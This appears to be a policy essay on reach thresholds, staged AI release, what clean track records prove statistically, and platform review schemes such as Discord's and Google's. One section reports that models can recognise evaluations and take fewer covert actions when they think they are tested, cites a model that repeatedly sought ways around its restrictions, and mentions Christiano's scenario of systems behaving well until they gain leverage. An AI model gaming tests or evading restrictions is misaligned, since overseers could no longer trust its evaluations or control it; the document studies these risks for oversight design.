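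Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that much of the danger comes from how a developer runs its business, not only from the properties of the models it releases. Poor security may let thieves steal a model, and staff may give a model control over research or internal computers long before its release. Rules that apply to one finished model at a time handle such problems badly. A regulator could instead place duties on any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research and development, and then examine its security, internal use and decision-making together. Startups would stay below the threshold, and the duties would continue when a new model replaced an old one.

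Basing duties on a developer's spending addresses internal deployment better than any user count, because the developer would face scrutiny even if its most advanced agent had no outside users. Company-wide duties can also apply before a system launches.

Triggers based on a developer's size are much less useful for deciding which of its services to examine. A large developer may run a hundred services, and nobody could tell from its research budget that one of them now pays invoices for 5,000 firms. These triggers also don't cover a deployer that builds on someone else's model. These are mostly arguments for using both kinds of trigger. The developer's size would determine who answers for security and the model's basic safety, and the service's reach would determine how closely somebody checks that service.

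### Growth that outruns the calendar

Critics of reach thresholds can reasonably point out that fourteen months is a long time for a service that grows in weeks. The Digital Services Act's six-month average causes a delay even without a dispute over classification. Suppose a new search service has 5 million EU users in January and doubles every month. It passes the threshold of 45 million in May, when it has 80 million. Its average for January to June is 52.5 million, so the provider can publish its first figure above the threshold in July, after a month with 160 million users. If the Commission designated it the same day, the duties would start in November. ChatGPT search grew more slowly, but OpenAI's figure still rose from 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, just under the threshold, to 120.4 million for the next six.

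Penalties take even longer. The Commission designated the shopping site Temu in May 2024, opened proceedings that October and fined it €200 million in May 2026. At the same pace, a fine for ChatGPT would come in August 2028, nearly three years after OpenAI's disclosure.

Part of this delay should not recur, because the Commission has now decided that a chatbot with web search can count as a search engine and should be able to deal with the next such chatbot faster. ChatGPT was also already subject to the Act's general obligations for search engines before the designation. Once a service is in the top tier, its provider must assess critical features before launching them, however quickly the service grows.

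These replies keep the average and the four-month wait, but legislators could shorten both. They could require monthly figures, as the Joint Research Centre's outside experts propose, and let a service enter the top tier based on its highest month instead of its average. For the hypothetical search service, that would move the trigger from July to about the start of June. Because one high month would be enough, it would also be harder for a company to stay out of the top tier by holding down its numbers for a few weeks, as banks do at year-end.

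Letting some duties start without a Commission decision would save more time. For ChatGPT, the Commission's deliberations took ten of the fourteen months. If a provider had to begin a basic risk assessment as soon as its own published user figure passed the threshold, it could argue about its legal category while the work went on. The AI Act's compute rule already works somewhat like this, since the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and can then try to persuade it that the model is an exception. A similar rule for user numbers would sometimes put a company through an assessment it did not owe. That seems a much smaller problem than a year in which tens of millions of people join a service that has had no such assessment.

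### Who can afford the rules

Heavier duties might also protect the companies they are meant to restrain, because a large firm can spread the cost over more users. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), an article by Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi that favours designating chatbots, cites two estimates of what compliance costs a large platform, $150 million (from the research arm of a technology trade association) and €260 million a year (from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation). If every designated service had to spend €260 million, Roblox, with 46.6 million EU users, would pay about €5.60 per user and Google Search about 70 cents. The real gap is probably smaller, because a more complex service has more to assess, but Roblox would still have to pay for lawyers, auditors and an advertising archive.

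The Commission's supervision fee adds little to this burden. It rises with the number of users but can't exceed 0.05% of the company's worldwide net income. A company with a profit of €1 billion therefore pays at most €500,000, and one that makes a loss pays nothing.

Schaal and colleagues cite the effects of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as evidence that regulation entrenches large firms. Research they cite found that market concentration rose by 17% after the law took effect, and a further study found that profits fell by 12.1% at small IT firms but only 4.6% at large ones. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the GDPR applies to companies of every size. A threshold of 45 million users exempts small firms entirely, so if anything it helps a startup compete with an established rival, at least until the startup approaches the threshold.

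The objection then becomes that a company might stop growing to avoid the cost. Banks near a threshold do trim their activities, but there is little sign of similar restraint in ChatGPT's user figures, which more than quadrupled in eighteen months and passed the threshold. One very successful company is weak evidence, though, because a service that expects to level off at 46 million users has far more reason to stay at 44 million than one on its way to 185 million. Such a service may not even need to turn users away, since providers report their own figures and have some freedom in deciding who counts as an active user.

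Smaller steps would weaken that incentive. A law could require a short risk assessment at 10 million users, an outside audit at 25 million and the full set of duties at 45 million, so that the duties would not all begin at once.

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach by easing some rules for small businesses. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) extends some of this relief to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business category, so that growth doesn't immediately expose them to rules written for large enterprises. This makes sense for most firms, which have little reach while they are small, but less so for those deploying AI agents, because they can add clients without adding many staff. If forty people ran the purchasing agent, their company could still count as a small business while the agent paid out €300 million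 a day.

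## Staged release and what a clean record proves

The user thresholds in EU law add duties after a service has grown. In a staged release, the developer decides before each increase in use whether the system is ready for it. The developer first limits who can use the system or what the system may do, and monitors the results. It then expands access, keeps it the same or withdraws the system, and monitors the system again after each expansion. The purchasing agent's deployer could begin with ten client firms and a €500 payment limit, check every payment for a month, and only then decide whether to admit a hundred.

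*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes the time between stages as a chance to reduce risk, for instance by monitoring malicious users and researching possible harms. This research can take weeks, months or years, and there is no standard timetable. Staged release also requires the limits on access to hold. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but someone leaked the model's parameters 12 days later.

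### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known early example of staged release. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media, so it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, in February. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

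*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) reports that between stages, OpenAI staff monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate movements. Four outside research groups also studied how readily readers believed the model's text, how extremists might use the model, what biases it had and how well software could detect its output.

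The monitors found people discussing misuse but no sign that anyone was writing code for it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues concede that they could easily have missed activity by states and sophisticated criminal groups, so the clean record is mostly evidence about the least capable attackers.

One research group showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda for ideologies such as white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a useful detector of machine-written text would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Its own detector had reached only about 95% by November, but OpenAI released the full model anyway. It was more inclined to do so because of a survey in which people rated the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter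 version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, a gain of only 0.19 points from the last increase in size.

OpenAI based its decision to release the full model on a small gain in capability and a lack of visible misuse, and hardly at all on whether defenders were ready. Holding the model back also became less effective over time. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI kept to its schedule partly to give future developers a test case.

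GPT-2's staged release is an imperfect precedent for managing reach. Each stage gave the public a more capable model, so the record of a smaller version was only indirect evidence about a larger one. OpenAI also could not withdraw a version if misuse appeared later, because it had published the parameters. The purchasing agent's deployer, by contrast, can keep the model fixed, change only the clients and the payment limit, and reverse either change in an afternoon.

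### The restricted releases of 2026

In 2026, leading developers limited access to new models mainly because the models had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In April, Anthropic judged its strongest model too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected partners working on cyber defence. It widened access in July, after the federal government signed off, according to Gadinis's *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). Starting with defenders makes sense because they can repair flaws before attackers have a similar tool.

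From June, a US executive order asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The arrangement was voluntary, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

Later that month the government went further and used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models. Anthropic temporarily disabled two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*). OpenAI then limited its new GPT-5.6 to customers whom the government had cleared (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The model was ready for a general launch about two weeks later (Holmberg,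 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). Both companies called the government's demands excessive for the safety problems it had identified. Informal negotiations ended both sets of restrictions (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*).

OpenAI also held back models on its own initiative. In August it paused work on a model called Astra because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the level that triggers extra safeguards under its safety framework, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Delays Next Major AI Model 'Astra' Over Critical Hacking Concerns* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risk. By contrast, Anthropic insisted that month that the safeguards on its own models were good enough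 for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

In September OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, a version that had become more persistent at completing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" because the company had to balance that persistence against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

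| Decision | What decided it, as far as is public |
|---|---|
| Full GPT-2 released, November 2019 | Small gain in capability; no strong evidence of misuse; rivals could build the same |
| Anthropic's top model limited to defenders, April 2026 | Capability |
| Same model opened more widely, July 2026 | Federal approval |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 restored, 2026 | Informal negotiation |
| GPT-5.6 opened to general users, July 2026 | Changes to the model and negotiation with the government |
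| GPT-6.1 Astra held back, September 2026 | Unauthorised behaviour |

Most of the limits in 2026 were based on what the models could do. Published accounts of how access was later widened mention approvals and negotiations, but not how many tasks the models had completed under restriction or how many had gone wrong. The White House does not plan to publish its framework for vetting models (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*), so outsiders can't check the government's standard either. In the clearest decision based on how a model behaved in use, OpenAI reduced access by pausing the internal deployment of a model that repeatedly looked for ways around its restrictions, GMX reports.

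### A watchdog modelled on FINRA

Complaints about these improvised decisions led to proposals for a permanent body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI, and Claims Journal reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop such a plan.

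Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Developers could volunteer at first, but would later have to take part in order to deploy a model in the United States, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

This would be more predictable than the negotiations of June, but a review before release can't draw on evidence from public use. Nguyen and colleagues argue that certifying a model once doesn't work when the system keeps changing, and recommend certifying the developer's processes and continuous monitoring. Thomas would have the body audit monitoring after deployment, and would let the government agency that oversees it suspend a model already in use. But membership would begin with organisations that maintain a model trained with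 at least 10²⁶ operations, so the purchasing agent's deployer would not be covered, just as it isn't under California's law.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access after an unflattering report, and the board could pick early users who resemble the people due to join next.

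Industry funding is the main weakness of the FINRA model. Nguyen and colleagues compare it to bond issuers paying the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 crisis. Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute on the lessons of financial crises, would allow self-regulatory bodies only a narrow role alongside public oversight.

Officials circulated a draft executive order for the plan, but it has since stalled (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). In late September the president and six companies signed a voluntary accord instead (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). President Trump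 called the accord "morally binding", but at the time of reporting it was unclear how it would be enforced (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). An auditor hired under the accord could usefully ask how much evidence a company had before each wider release.

### What a clean run rules out

Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of failing seriously on each task, and the tasks are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the others. The chance that one task goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* tasks in a row go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the more surprising a long clean run would be. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would have given the clean run less than a 5% chance. The highest value left satisfies

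(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 clean tasks, the upper bound on the rate of serious failures is 0.3%. At that rate, the next million tasks would produce 3,000 serious failures. More generally, if the whole record so far contains *n* clean tasks and the next stage contains *g* times as many, the bound on expected failures in that stage is 3/*n* × *gn*, or 3*g*.

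The bound on failures in the next stage depends only on how many times larger that stage is than the clean record. The bound is 30 failures whether a deployer goes from a thousand clean tasks to ten thousand more or from a million to ten million more. A longer record justifies a larger next stage in absolute terms, but not a larger multiple.

The bound is a ceiling, not a forecast, since an agent with 1,000 clean tasks may never fail. Someone who began by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely would estimate an average rate of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* clean tasks. That implies about *g* failures in the next stage instead of 3*g*, or roughly 1,000 in the next million tasks after 1,000 clean ones. Evaluators may have good reasons to expect far fewer, such as tests of the software or the record of a similar agent, but those reasons need evidence beyond the clean run.

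A deployer can use the rule to choose the size of each stage. If it can tolerate 30 expected failures in the next stage, that stage should contain at most ten times as many tasks as the record so far. Here are three ways to go from 1,000 completed tasks to about a million, assuming each stage ends without a failure before the next begins.

| Plan | Stages | Bound on expected failures in each stage |
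|---|---|---|
| One jump | 1 | About 3,000 |
| Multiply the total by ten each time | 3 | 27 |
| Double the total each time | 10 | 3 |

The slower plans are safer because the deployer can stop after the first few failures. If each stage lasts a month, the doubling plan takes ten months, and clients have to wait for a product that may work well. A stage also has to last long enough for its failures to appear. A supplier may take six weeks to complain about a missing payment, and a deployer that widened access after four weeks would count some failures as successes.

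The purchasing agent in the first section had two clean years with fifty client firms before a third year with five thousand. Suppose the fifty firms together gave it 1,000 tasks a day, or about 730,000 over the two years. At the same rate per firm, five thousand firms would give it 36.5 million tasks in the third year, 50 times as many. The bound is therefore 150 serious failures that year, or about three a week. The two clean years are good evidence that serious failures are rare per task, but they can't show that the third year will be free of them.

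### When the next stage differs from the last

The rule assumes that checkers catch every serious failure. If they catch only a fraction *d* of them, the bound becomes 3/(*dn*). An agent whose checkers catch one failure in ten therefore needs 10,000 apparently clean tasks to match 1,000 fully checked ones. Better checking lets a company expand the agent's use faster at the same bound, which gives it a commercial reason to pay for that checking.

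The assumption that tasks are independent is a more serious problem. In the earlier example, 1,000 firms share one agent, and each year there is some chance that a common flaw stops them all. Two years of operation might produce millions of clean tasks, but only two yearly chances for such a flaw to appear. With *n* = 2 the approximation no longer works, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 78% on the yearly chance of a shared failure. The deployer would have to look for shared flaws directly, for example by testing what happens when a common supplier of data or computing fails.

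New users may also differ from earlier ones. Cyber defenders chosen by a developer are among the people least likely to misuse a model, so several months without misuse by them would be almost no evidence of how the public will behave. Those months could still provide useful evidence about accidents. A deployer could get a more representative sample by choosing some early clients at random from its waiting list.

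A clean record also doesn't cover new permissions. If a system has made a hundred thousand clean payments below €500, its record doesn't show how it would handle payments of €5,000, which are more attractive to fraudsters. The count of clean payments should restart from zero for the higher limit, even if the old record gives some reassurance about the software. A major model update should restart at least part of the count too.

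Any trial of practical size will probably miss very rare harms. If an agent does something disastrous once in ten million tasks, a trial of a million tasks has less than a 10% chance of revealing it. At 100 million tasks a day, the agent would do it about ten times a day. For harms that would be unacceptable even once, a clean trial is the wrong kind of evidence, and the deployer needs a limit that makes the harmful action impossible.

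### Systems that recognise a test

Models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues reported, so a model may also behave well because it has recognised a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use and asked them to identify which came from tests. The best models did far better than chance, but not as well as people.

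A model's ability to recognise tests is a problem only if it behaves differently in tests than in deployment. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that models they studied took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test. If a model behaves this way, even a million clean tests would put an upper limit only on how often it fails in tests.

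Staged release partly solves the problem of systems recognising artificial tests, because the tasks are real. It doesn't help if a system's behaviour depends on the stakes. The influence-seeking systems in Christiano's story behave well until they have enough leverage to stop, so their good conduct with small payments wouldn't show how they would handle large ones. There is little evidence that deployed agents deliberately wait in this way. Still, a deployer can guard against the possibility with fairly little effort by keeping the first large payments reversible and checking all of them, however good the earlier record.

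### Driverless cars

California has permitted driverless cars in stages for years. Its Department of Motor Vehicles grants separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deployment to the public. The permits can restrict where, when and in what weather the cars drive. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them.

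On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed General Motors' Cruise and Alphabet's Waymo to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Just over a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

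The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The case supports staged permission in one respect, because the state could take most of the cars off the road in a day. But regulators had relied on Cruise to report its own failures, and a clean record is weak evidence of safety when the company can leave failures out of it.

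Waymo's safety evidence has improved with mileage, starting with the most common harms. A study by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo covered 7.1 million miles without a human driver and found about 80% fewer crashes with reported injuries than among human drivers in the same areas. Serious injuries were too rare for a firm comparison. By 56.7 million miles, the company's researchers could report 85% fewer crashes involving serious injuries. Waymo has an interest in these results, but the crash reports behind them are public.

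Showing that self-driving cars cause fewer deaths takes far more driving than showing that they cause fewer injuries. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. This applies the 3/*n* rule to a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Even if nobody had died in 56.7 million miles, the upper bound would be 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate. If a regulator required proof about deaths before allowing any deployment, that proof would be almost impossible to collect. The regulator can reasonably use injuries as an early signal, provided that whatever reduces injuries also reduces deaths.

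Waymo's long driving record did not reveal every problem in time. In December 2025, after more than 100 million driverless miles, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Later that month, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. Many Waymo cars sent confirmation requests to remote staff at the same time, and some stopped in the road while the requests were pending. Millions of separate trips had provided little evidence of what would happen when so many cars needed help together.

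Regulators of AI purchasing agents would have less data, because nobody keeps public records of misdirected payments the way police record crashes. To show that its agent was safer than human staff, a deployer would first have to find out how often purchasing clerks pay the wrong supplier.

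## Platform reviews that begin when an application grows

A platform that hosts other people's software can usually count an application's users itself, and can cut off the application's access to data within minutes. Few regulators can do either, so platforms have had more practice with reviews triggered by growth. The chat service Discord has one of the clearest triggers. Its users gather in communities called servers, and the people who run a server can add bots to welcome new members, run games or remove spam.

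### Discord's rule until June 2026

Many bots respond only to commands. Others ask for up to three kinds of sensitive data: the member list, members' online status and activities, and the content of messages. A bot that scans all messages for phishing links could also copy them, and most of the people who wrote them had no say in adding the bot.

In 2020 Discord began requiring bots in 100 or more servers to get its approval to keep access to this data and to join more servers. It described the rule as a step against bad actors. Developers could apply once a bot was in 76 servers, and Discord's staff would read each application and aim to answer within five business days. If they met that target, a bot whose developer applied immediately would have had to stop growing only if it gained 24 servers in about a week.

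Longer approvals also affected people other than the developers. In May 2026, a customer of Intercom, which sells customer-service software, got an error message when trying to add Intercom's bot to a Discord server. The company's support team said the bot was awaiting Discord's verification, and Intercom's engineers could not give a date for a fix, according to *Discord integration* (2026), a thread on Intercom's forum.

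### Counting people instead of servers

Discord's *A Note to App Developers*, published on 10 June 2026, replaced the count of servers with a count of people. An app that uses the sensitive data now needs review once 10,000 people across all its servers can use the app, whether or not they do. Röttger and colleagues would count only people who send requests to a model, but Discord's broader count suits a bot that reads messages, because the bot also reads the messages of members who never use it.

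Discord's *Updated Requirements to How Apps Access Data in Servers* explains that the company designed the old rule for the platform as it was in 2020, and that the rule missed apps that were in just a few very large communities. A bot in a single server with 200,000 members, for example, needed no review. The new count includes that bot, but Discord acknowledges that a bot in 50 large servers might reach the threshold while a bot in 200 small ones might not. A bot in 200 servers of 40 members each needed a data review under the old rule but no longer does, because it can read the messages of at most 8,000 people. This trade-off seems good if harm rises with the number of people affected, but worse if people write their most private messages in small servers.

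Developers can't look up their app's user count. They learn that it has passed 10,000 only when Discord notifies them. This makes it harder to stay just below the threshold, as some banks do at reporting dates, though a developer could roughly estimate the count by adding up the membership of the app's servers.

After the notice, the developer has 90 days to apply. If the developer applies in time, the app keeps its access until Discord decides. Reviewers ask whether the app still uses the data and whether it needs it for its stated purpose. If the developer misses the deadline or the use breaks Discord's policies, the app loses access to the data but keeps its other features, and the developer can apply again at any time. If an application is unclear or incomplete, Discord may give the developer more time to correct it before cutting off access.

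Discord's approval now lasts only a year, because an app may serve a very different purpose by then. Yearly renewal takes honest developers some time and is slow to catch dishonest ones. An app that began selling members' messages the week after approval could continue for almost a year before its next review. Discord could require a new review whenever an app's purpose changes, but it would have to detect the change itself or rely on the developer to report it.

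A review requirement may reduce access to data even before a reviewer reads any applications. According to Discord's *You might not need a privileged intent*, many developers turn on access to sensitive data out of habit or because they were following a tutorial. A bot that responds to typed words can often use Discord's built-in slash commands, which work without access to messages. Its developer then avoids both the application and the yearly renewals.

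### Pausing growth or reviewing during it

Apps can now keep joining servers while Discord reviews their use of data. Suppose an app has 10,000 users when its developer gets the notice to apply, and that number doubles every month. If the developer waits the full 90 days to apply, the app will have about 80,000 users. If the review takes another six weeks, it will have about 226,000 when Discord decides. The June announcement sets a deadline for developers but none for Discord's reviewers. A rejection stops the app from collecting more messages, but Discord can't retrieve messages the developer has already copied.

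A pause would have kept this app near its threshold and given its developer a strong reason to apply on the first day. It would also have meant that developers and their customers suffered from a slow review, as Intercom's customer did. Discord still uses a pause, but only for a separate verification. According to Discord's *Getting Your App Verified*, an app must complete this verification, which includes an identity check, before it can pass 100 servers.

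Whether to pause an application's growth during a review should depend mainly on whether the platform can undo the harm if its decision comes late. A bot that posts clumsy welcome messages can safely keep growing. A pause on new clients makes more sense for the purchasing agent, because money sent to a fraudster is often gone by the next day. As a compromise, platforms could let an application grow to twice the trigger during the review, though none of these platforms does so. The app in the example would then stop at 20,000 users after a month. Letting developers apply early, as Discord did at 76 servers, would make such stops less common.

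### Google's cap of 100 users

Google pauses growth much earlier when an app asks to read or change data in people's Google accounts. It classifies some access, such as reading calendar events, as "sensitive", and broader access, such as full control of a Gmail account, as "restricted". Until Google approves an app for either kind of access, people who try to connect it see a warning, and only 100 new users can grant it access. The cap covers the lifetime of the developer's project and nobody can reset it, according to Google's *Manage App Audience*. Once 100 people have joined, Google may disable sign-in.

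To get approval for sensitive data, a developer must justify each kind of access and supply a video showing how the app uses it. Google's *Sensitive scope verification* allows up to 10 days for this review. For restricted data, Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an estimate of six weeks. Google also refuses access broader than the app needs, so an app that only sends email can't have full control of the mailbox.

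Apps that handle restricted data through an outside server need a yearly security assessment by a Google-approved firm, according to Google's *Restricted scope verification*. The depth of the assessment depends on how sensitive the data is, how many users the app has for each type of data, and Google's internal risk indicators. At the deepest level, the assessor inspects the settings of the cloud system that stores the data. The assessor tests the complete application each year, even if the developer has changed nothing. Google may suspend an app if its developer does not fix a critical flaw.

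Google's rules also cover new permissions, which makes them a useful precedent for AI agents. If an approved app starts asking for another kind of sensitive data before Google has reviewed the request, the warning and the 100-user cap return, even if the app has gained no users.

However, the cap doesn't apply to apps that only one organisation's staff use. Google leaves any approval of those apps to the organisation's administrators. An internal agent that reads the email of 50,000 employees could therefore operate without Google ever reviewing it.

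### Limits that rise with a record

WhatsApp limits how many different people a business can message within 24 hours, apart from replies in customer-service conversations, and raises the limit if the business behaves well. *Messaging Limits*, published by WhatsApp's owner, Meta, sets the starting limit at 250. A business can qualify for 2,000 by verifying itself or by sending 2,000 well-rated messages to different people within 30 days, after which Meta analyses the quality of its messages. The later levels are 10,000, 100,000 and unlimited. A business moves up a level within six hours if its messages are of high quality and it has used at least half its limit in the past week.

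These steps are large compared with the evidence behind them. A business with a limit of 2,000 can qualify for 10,000 after messaging 1,000 people. Even if all 1,000 messages went well, by the 3/*n* rule for clean records there could still be up to 30 serious problems in the next 10,000. That may be acceptable for unwanted advertising, since the recipient can block the sender, but the same increase would be much too fast for payments.

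Under the current rules, described in Meta's *Upcoming changes to messaging limits*, WhatsApp also no longer lowers a business's messaging limit when its quality rating falls. Until October 2025, a phone number that Meta had flagged for poor quality for seven days dropped one level. Poor messages can block the next increase, but this doesn't affect a business that already has an unlimited allowance. Meta can still penalise a business that breaks its other rules.

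OpenAI assigns developers who build on its models to usage tiers based on their payment history. Each tier limits how much an organisation can spend a month and how many requests it can send a minute, according to OpenAI's *Rate limits*. The company reduced the number of paid tiers from five to three on 6 October 2026, according to its *Changelog*.

| Tier | Total purchases needed | Monthly usage limit |
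|---|---|---|
| Build | $5 | $500 |
| Launch | $100 | $5,000 |
| Grow | $500 | $200,000 |

The upgrades are automatic. An organisation can now reach the top tier by paying $500, with no waiting period. An older version of the table, which a user copied into the forum thread *How to move up in Usage Tiers*, required $1,000 and at least 30 days since the first payment. If the purchasing agent used two cents' worth of OpenAI's models per order, its deployer could process 10 million orders a month at the top tier, and the tier system would not require anyone to ask what the agent was buying.

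OpenAI introduced these limits to prevent overload, share capacity fairly, and deter abuse, and it monitors misuse separately. It also advises developers to cap each user's activity and consider manually reviewing anyone who exceeds the cap.

### Access that depends on identity

OpenAI uses a different test for its most permissive cybersecurity models. In February 2026 it started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives verified security workers models that refuse fewer requests. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" is hard to judge because it could come from someone repairing a system or someone planning to attack it. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company argued that risk also depends on the user and the level of access, so objective checks such as identity verification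 should help decide who gets more access.

In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), GPT-5.5 with ordinary access refused to write a working attack on a published software flaw. With trusted access, it wrote the attack but would not try it on a live target. The specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber, for which OpenAI required stronger verification, wrote the attack and tried it on a live target.

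The programme is now called Daybreak and has two trust tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced security requests, in which the specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% through Red and the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% through Blue. These figures measure how much more approved users can do, not whether the checks keep attackers out.

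OpenAI decides who can use its cyber models by considering an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Heavy use or spending doesn't earn access, and OpenAI warns that a purchase alone doesn't guarantee it. Approved users may not build the models into products for their own customers unless they join a separate partner programme. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes this programme, which means that OpenAI makes a separate decision before outside customers can benefit from the models.

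Individual members also need a hardware security key, a physical device that makes an account harder to steal. A member who removes their last qualifying key can lose approval and must verify their identity again, with no guarantee of readmission. OpenAI removed some users because of an error in its verification process, apologised, and asked them to reapply.

The number of users would be a poor trigger for reviewing powerful cyber tools, since one attacker is enough to cause harm. But strict identity checks can exclude many legitimate defenders. In April OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, while Anthropic was giving its restricted model to about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

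### Which schemes use both reach and record

Some platforms use growth as a reason to check an application, while others use a good record as a reason to let it grow.

| Scheme | Trigger | Growth meanwhile | Repeat checks | What ends or limits access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord data review | 10,000 people with access to an app that uses sensitive data | Continues | Yearly | Missed deadline or rejection |
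| Google | Request for sensitive data; the outside assessment deepens with users | Stops at 100 users until approval | Yearly where an assessment applies | Rejection or an unrepaired critical flaw |
| WhatsApp | Good messages and use of half the limit | Continues up to the current limit | At each increase | Poor quality blocks increases |
| OpenAI usage tiers | Total purchases | Continues up to the current limit | None for the tier | Monthly usage limit |
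| Trusted Access for Cyber | Application with proof of identity and purpose | Customer-facing use needs a separate programme | Account-security conditions apply throughout | Loss of a qualifying key or plan |

Google clearly considers both an app's reach and its track record. More users can bring a deeper assessment, and Google may adjust the 100-user cap based on the app's history and its developer's reputation. WhatsApp considers both to a lesser degree, because a business that nears its limit gets a quality check, but the check gets no stricter between 2,000 and 100,000 recipients. Discord's data review depends only on reach, and OpenAI's usage tiers depend only on payment. Under WhatsApp's approach, a clean record would keep raising the purchasing agent's payment limit while the checks stayed the same. Under Google's approach, a clean record could also raise the limit, but the agent would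 face a more thorough assessment as clients joined.

### Splitting one application into many

A developer can avoid a size threshold by running one application under several names. Discord counts each app separately. According to Cakey Bot's *Custom Bot Intent Verification*, a guide for customers of a bot service, Discord's data review applies only to a custom bot with more than 10,000 users. A service that ran 1,000 custom bots with 5,000 users each could therefore handle the data of up to five million people without a data review. Customers also have innocent reasons to want their own bots.

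Google counts users by project. Nango's *Google security review*, a software vendor's guide, recommends a separate project for development because that project gets its own 100 test users. This is legitimate, since Google also recommends separate projects for testing. But if each of the purchasing agent's 5,000 clients connected one account, 50 unverified projects with 100 users each could cover them all, though every client would see a warning screen.

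Meta now prevents the simplest version of splitting on WhatsApp by making all the phone numbers in a company's business portfolio share one limit. Previously, each number had its own. OpenAI likewise sets its usage tiers by organisation.

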